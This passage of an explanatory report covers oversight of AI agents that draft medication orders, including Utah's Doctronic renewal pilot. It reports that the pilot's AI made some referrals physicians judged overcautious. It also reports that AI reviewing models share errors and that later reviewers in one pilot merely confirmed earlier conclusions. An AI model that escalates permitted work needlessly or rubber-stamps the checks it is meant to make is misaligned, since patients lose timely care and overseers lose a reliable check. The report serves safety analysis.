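Missing data can let an error through every check. If nobody has recorded a patient's kidney disease, the rules, the reviewing model and a doctor who has never met the patient will all pass an order for 40 mEq of potassium. A fourth check that reads the same record will pass it too. Kichline and colleagues assume complete dependence when two tasks follow the same faulty procedure and nobody has a chance to notice the fault in between. This would happen if a hospital copied one potassium protocol, with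 a typing error in the dose, into the instructions for the agent, the rules and the reviewing model.

People can also trust the check before theirs, so a doctor may read an order less carefully after an earlier check has wrongly passed it. The same can happen with language models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewing stages could see the conclusions of earlier ones and only confirmed them. A hospital can prevent this between automated checks by giving the reviewing model the order and the record but not the results of the rule-based checks.

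Checks may also compete for the same staff. A pharmacist who spends the morning clearing the reviewing model's false alarms has less time for the orders the model passed, which include every error it missed.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A reviewing model is likely to approve an agent's mistake if it makes the same mistake itself, and buying the two from different companies may not prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

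Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When two checks have the same miss rate, the correlation between their misses equals *a* in the formula above, so these models were slightly more dependent than THERP's high level. When one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time.

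Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A vote of the three leading models was right in 93.3% of cases, compared with 91.5% for a vote of 11 large and small models. A hospital shouldn't choose a poor reviewer just because it makes different mistakes.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges would, and it did no better than its best member except on one task, where it gained a negligible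 0.2 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, found that the errors of three leading models that checked other agents' work overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Whether this is close to independence depends on how often the models were wrong. If overlap means the share of all their errors that two models have in common, two independent models that are each wrong 30% of the time will overlap by about 18%, while two that are each wrong 5% of the time will overlap by less than 3%.

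Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude.

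None of these studies tested models on drug orders, and the amount of dependence varies with the task. A reviewing model from another company is still a sensible choice, but the safety case should assume at least moderate dependence until the hospital has measured how often that model misses the agent's real errors.

### What another check costs

Adding a check always appears to help, because multiplying by another miss rate can't increase the calculated number of errors. Suppose the hospital includes a pharmacist who catches half of the severe errors on her own. If the checks miss errors independently, she would cut the number reaching patients from 11 to 6, which is within the limit. At high dependence, she would cut it only from 65 to 49.

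The most obvious drawback of adding another reviewing model is false alarms. The agent drafts about 93,500 correct orders a year, and a model that wrongly flagged 2.6% of them, as Gemma did in the planted-error study, would raise about 2,400 false alarms. Suppose that this model catches 85% of severe errors on its own and that its misses have a correlation of 0.56 with those of the first model. It would then catch only 37% of the errors that the first one missed. About 7 severe errors a year would reach patients instead of 11, so staff would deal with up to 2,400 more false alarms to stop four severe errors. That may well be worthwhile, but the hospital should consider both numbers before deciding.

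The hospital could let any one of several reviewers stop an order, so that a majority can't outvote a correct warning. The six reviewers in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* had false-alarm rates from 1% to 14%. Under this rule they would stop at least 14% of correct orders, or about 13,000 a year, and as many as 39% if no two reviewers flagged the same correct order.

Every false alarm also delays a correct order. At a rate of 2.6%, about 50 of the agent's 2,000 potassium orders a year would wait for someone to review them. An hour's wait is unlikely to hurt a patient with a potassium of 3.1, but it could be dangerous at 2.3.

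The most serious cost is weaker attention. If clinicians rely on the new check and read less carefully, they can cancel its benefit. In the example with independent misses, 22 severe errors reach the clinician, who catches half. This table shows how far her catch rate would have to fall before patients were worse off than without the new check:

| Share of the 22 errors that the new check catches | Severe errors left for the clinician | Patients are worse off if her catch rate falls below |
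|---|---|---|
| 85% (independent misses) | 3 | Never |
| 37% (correlation of 0.56) | 14 | 20% |
| 10% (almost the same model) | 20 | 44% |

Adding an independent check helps even if the clinician stops reading altogether, but adding a near copy of the first reviewing model does harm if the clinician's catch rate falls by more than six percentage points. Such a fall is plausible, since less experienced nurses in the double-check simulation described earlier caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs.

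A hospital can reduce all these burdens by using the extra reviewer only for the most dangerous orders. If those make up 5% of the drafts, the 2,400 false alarms fall to about 120.

### Improving the agent or adding a check

If the checks kept their catch rates, halving the agent's severe errors from 500 to 250 would halve the number reaching patients at any level of dependence. The number would fall from 11 to 6 if misses were independent and from 65 to 32 at high dependence. At high dependence, this is a much larger reduction than the pharmacist's, from 65 to 49, and it adds no false alarms or delays. With the present three checks, the agent could make about 440 severe errors a year and stay within the limit of 10 if misses were independent, 215 at moderate dependence and only 77 at high dependence.

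But the benefit depends on which errors the vendor removes. The rules already catch 350 of the 500. If an update eliminates 250 of those 350, the vendor can truthfully say it has halved the severe error rate, but the 150 errors that the rules miss remain, and as many errors reach patients as before. If an update instead eliminates only the 22 errors that pass both the rules and the second model, the error rate falls by less than 5%, but none of the 500 reaches a patient. The hospital should therefore collect the errors that get past its automated checks, send them to the vendor, and judge each update by how many such errors remain.

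Improving the agent matters most for omissions, because a fourth reviewer of its drafts can't flag an order that the agent never drafted.

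## Releasing an agent in stages and watching it in use

Even after an agent passes its tests in the simulated record system, a hospital should give it authority in stages and begin each new stage only when the results so far justify it.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's orders | What the hospital should show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent works on real records, but the staff treating the patients don't see its drafts | The agent makes severe errors in under 0.5% of drafts and misses no more needed orders than doctors do |
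| Sign-off on every order | Each draft takes effect only after a clinician approves it | Severe errors would stay within the limit even without that approval |
| Review afterwards | Orders take effect at once, and a clinician reviews every one soon after | Reviewers find few errors and reverse them before they do serious harm |
| Sampled audit | Orders take effect at once, and clinicians review a random share | There is no further stage |

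In shadow mode, an agent drafts orders that the doctor can't see. When a patient's potassium is 3.1, for example, the agent drafts an order while the doctor writes her own, and pharmacists then judge both without knowing who wrote which. An agent that drafts 100,000 orders a year produces 600 in just over two days, but those would cover only a few patients and staff. A random sample of 600 drawn from two months would include nights, weekends and newly arrived junior doctors. The hospital can also count the agent's omissions safely at this stage, because patients get their usual care whatever the agent does.

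In shadow mode, the agent's drafts never enter the record, so the hospital can't see whether the agent would order potassium again after its own first order. Nobody has to act on the drafts either, so the hospital can't tell how carefully doctors will read them. It learns both in the second stage, which ideally starts with low-risk orders on one or two wards. The hospital can plant errors to measure what share the doctors catch, and add wards as long as the number of severe errors that pass every check stays within its limit.

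The biggest step is to stop requiring sign-off, because that removes a check. The earlier table of limits allowed an agent to get 0.2% of renewals wrong if the checks stopped half of the errors. If sign-off was the check that stopped them, the limit without it is 0.1%, and the hospital needs about 3,000 error-free renewals to show that the agent meets that limit. For an order with a limit of 1 in 10,000, such as potassium, it needs about 30,000 error-free orders. An agent that drafts 2,000 potassium orders a year would take 15 years to produce that many, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. Potassium orders should therefore keep sign-off unless many hospitals pool their results for the same version of the agent.

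Reviewing orders afterwards also protects patients only from errors that are slow to cause harm. A patient may swallow 80 mEq of potassium within an hour of the order, so a review the next morning comes too late. But if the agent wrongly renews a drug for 90 days, a reviewer can cancel the renewal the next day, before the patient has taken more than a tablet or two.

### Rules for stopping

The hospital should write its stopping rules before release, because they will be harder to agree on once staff depend on the agent. For the agent in the running example, they might be:

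- Pause one type of order after any severe error of that type reaches a patient, until someone has found the cause.
- Pause the whole agent if five severe errors reach patients within three months.
- Pause the whole agent if it writes in the wrong patient's record or does something its permissions should have prevented.
- Go back one stage if the doctors' catch rate on planted errors falls below the figure in the safety case.

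The second rule is based on an average of six severe errors a year, the target that keeps the total at 10 or fewer in most years. At that average, five or more severe errors would occur by chance in only about 2% of three-month periods.

At all times, someone on duty needs the authority and the technical means to switch the agent off without asking the vendor. The hospital should also practise switching it off, because if doctors have come to expect a draft order for every low potassium result, some patients could go untreated on the first morning the drafts stop.

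### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

The best-documented example of such a staged release is in Utah. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions, but Utah's AI office can temporarily waive some rules so that a company can test a product.

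The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The system compares this information with her prescription history in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. It then asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies and other drugs, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

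The contract has three phases:

1. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewals go out first and physicians review every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

News reports often describe the first phase differently from the contract, which mentions only the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, for example, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so this would mean about 2,250 reviews or more.

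By the 3/n rule, 250 error-free cases would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%, which is 12 times the 0.1% limit for renewals without sign-off. If the 250 cases cover the whole drug list, there would be little more than one patient per drug. Perhaps 12 of the patients would take a blood thinner, and 12 error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. Reviewing 250 cases in each drug class would be much better, because the 1.2% bound would then apply to blood thinners too.

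A clean second phase would lower the limit to 0.3%, but only if physicians review all 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the plan for this phase is to check 10% of cases. If those roughly 100 cases were all clean, they would show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

The contract also doesn't say what results would allow the next phase or stop the pilot. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

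### Results from the first nine months

The state has published figures for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of those cases and overcautious in 31%.

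Doctronic prefers a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the score. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first approved, and had objected to 9% of them, only about 83% of all renewals would have satisfied both. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so they could easily have missed anything it had failed to ask about.

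On 22 October 2026, KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published fuller data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the data. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

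Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is at most 26%, which seems to conflict with the 72% above. The 72% probably leaves out requests that never reached a decision, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up. The 13 renewals may be the 3% that neither physician approved. In that case, physicians reviewed about 430 renewals, and the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 5%.

A rate of 3% is not obviously worse than what doctors achieve. Pharmacists in EQUIP found errors in 3.9% of the orders that doctors copied onto a fresh chart, though they used a different definition of error. The missing figure is how often two physicians disagree about a renewal written by a third. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies in its programme to publish their AI's disagreement rate next to such a human baseline. It also expects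 them to publish the date of each change of phase and the results that justified it, which would partly make up for the missing pass marks.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had graded the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at worst (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). An outside security test found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse of the chatbot, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. But physicians were checking every renewal, so the safety record reflects their checks as much as the AI's performance. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state.

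The pilot still appears to be in its first phase. In July, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026).

### The dispute over the pilot

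In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. It argued that each refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In its reply, it noted that a physician reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also cited physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). This is a good answer for the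 first phase, but the board's objection is stronger for the later phases, when a patient may take the drug before any doctor has seen the renewal.

The state also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board then ratified the letter unanimously at its May meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

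Much of the dispute is about what data the AI can access. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state concedes much of this in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A dispensing record doesn't show new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Such changes matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

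The memorandum nevertheless recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full record. Pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and by one estimate 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Requiring the full record could exclude the people who most need the service. This is a reasonable argument for low-risk drugs, but the comparison with emergency refills is imperfect because those cover at most 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and the pharmacist often knows the patient.

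The memorandum also relies on the drug list to exclude medicines that need routine blood tests. But the list in the contract includes furosemide, the drug that left the patient in the first section with critically low potassium. The state proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days for chlorthalidone, which also makes the body lose potassium, but no such rule for furosemide. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and asking patients on three blood-thinning drugs about signs of bleeding before each refill.

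According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), that vendors can change a product substantially after a customer has accepted it, with much less scrutiny than at the start. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the approach to regulation is flawed, and wants common standards for licensing AI as states license doctors.

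### Utah's later pilots

Utah has since approved several more pilots. Legion Health renews prescriptions for less serious mental health conditions, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Nolla Health's AI goes beyond renewals and chooses new treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that since 5 October, adults in Utah have been able to scan their faces with the company's app and receive a prescription for one of eight acne creams or gels.

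Physicians check Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. They review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if all 500 are clean. These are weak guarantees, but the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a smaller number of cases is easier to defend here than for blood thinners. The company met the medical board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

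At about the same time, the state also approved August AI to refill drugs for long-term conditions and Expect Fitness to offer pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, which is better than reducing it automatically after a fixed number of patients. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment.

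### Audits and control charts

Once clinicians stop reading every order, the hospital has to find new problems from a sample. The agent in the running example drafts about 1,900 orders a week, so a 10% audit covers 190. With an error rate of 6.5%, about 12 of those will be wrong in an average week. The count will vary, and a control chart helps the hospital distinguish ordinary variation from a real change. It plots the error rate each week between two limits:

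**Limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the usual error rate and n is the number of orders in the weekly sample. For the agent, the limits are 6.5% plus or minus 5.4 points, or about 1.1% and 11.9%. The hospital should investigate if it finds 23 or more wrong orders in a week, or if it finds only one or two, because so few may mean the auditors have stopped looking carefully. If the agent's error rate doubled to 13%, the chart would give a warning in the first week about two times out of three.

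The same chart works badly for severe errors, which make up only 0.5% of drafts. A weekly sample contains about one, and the upper limit is just under four. If the severe error rate doubled, the count would reach four only about one week in eight, so the hospital would wait two months on average for a warning. It can do better by auditing all of the most dangerous orders, or by plotting the number of audited orders between severe errors. That gap should average 200, and a run of much shorter gaps suggests that the error rate has risen.

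An audit sample is better at finding a fault that affects every order of one kind. In the earlier example, a software update made the agent double every potassium dose, affecting 38 orders a week. A 10% sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample 86%. But the audit may not find the fault until most of the 38 patients have taken the drug. Ordinary software can detect it sooner by tracking simple statistics for all orders, such as the median daily potassium dose. If the median jumps from 40 to 80 mEq overnight, the software can pause potassium orders before anyone reviews a chart.

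To find missing orders, the hospital also needs a regular list of patients with untreated abnormal results, such as low potassium. The auditors should not work for the vendor. Lack of independence from the vendor was a weakness of the early data from Utah.

### Retesting after updates

A vendor can change an agent's behaviour without replacing the model, for example by making it ask for help less often. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its referrals overcautious. Those referrals made up about 9% of all cases, so the change could help many patients. But physicians would then have reviewed the first 250 patients under different rules from those used afterwards.

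A hospital should refuse automatic updates and take each new version through a shorter form of the original release:

1. The new version repeats the simulated test cases, including the secret ones.
2. It runs in shadow mode beside the old version for a week or two, on the same patients.
3. Pharmacists read the orders on which the two versions differ, plus a small random sample of the rest.
4. One ward uses the new version first, and the hospital keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back.

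Reading only the drafts that differ saves a lot of time. If the two versions disagree on 3% of 3,800 drafts, the pharmacists have 114 pairs to judge. They still need the random sample because both versions may make the same mistake. Changes in the hospital, such as a new potassium protocol or different units for laboratory results, also require retesting.

### Incident reports

If a doctor signs an agent's order for 80 mEq and a nurse reports the overdose, the incident form will probably record a prescribing error by the doctor. The hospital may then give her more training and never learn that the agent has made the same mistake on four other wards. A useful report needs at least:

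- the version of the model and the scaffold
- the agent's original draft and any changes the doctor made
- the data the agent had read, and when
- the checks the order passed and any alerts that somebody dismissed

Software can attach all of this automatically, which is more reliable than asking a busy nurse to find out. The Utah contract similarly requires Doctronic to log every decision, tell pharmacists that a renewal comes from an AI, and report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of.

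The words "becomes aware of" could exclude some injuries, because a patient who arrives in an emergency department with low potassium may not mention a prescription renewal from three weeks earlier. A hospital can also start with patients who come in with drug injuries and check whether they had a recent order from the agent.

### Who answers for an error

A doctor who signs an agent's draft is usually as responsible for it as if she had written it. The hospital may also be liable for what its employees do and for how it chose, set up and supervised the agent. The vendor may be liable for a defective product or a broken contract. How a court would divide liability depends on the country and the facts, and the law is not yet settled because agents are so new.

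Responsibility is less clear without a signature. When a doctor renews a prescription, Jaiswal and colleagues note, the patient can identify a clinician, a licence, a medical board and an insurer. They contrast this with an automated renewal, where responsibility could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service.

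Under Utah's contract, patients can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance. But the state agreed not to discipline clinicians whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Patients shouldn't have to depend on a regulator to find such terms after an AI service has launched.

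Responsibility works best when it falls on whoever could have prevented the error. The vendor controls the model, the hospital controls permissions and staffing, and the doctor controls only what she has time and information to check. The hospital's contract with the vendor should therefore require notice of updates and access to the agent's logs, and should not let the vendor shift the cost of a software fault to the doctor who signed.

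### Rules for medical devices

In the United States, an agent that drafts orders may or may not count as a medical device. The answer depends largely on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

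1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent has a good case for meeting the fourth condition if it shows the doctor the potassium of 3.1, the kidney function and the dosing rule, but not if it shows only "40 mEq". The revised guidance is also less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

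The exemption depends on whether the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but the automation bias experiments suggest that she may not do so. A vendor's statement that its agent is exempt is therefore not evidence that sign-off works, and it may mean the FDA has never examined the product.

An agent that issues orders alone can't rely on this exemption, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. The later phases of Doctronic's service would therefore seem to fall outside it. But the FDA declined to comment on the pilot when it began, saying the issue was outside its remit, and has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the state is in practice the pilot's only regulator.

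European law has no equivalent general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions usually needs an assessment by an independent body, and the requirements get stricter as the possible harm increases. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but these don't apply yet. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also cover software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Stronger rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. In England, the NHS standards on clinical risk described earlier also apply.
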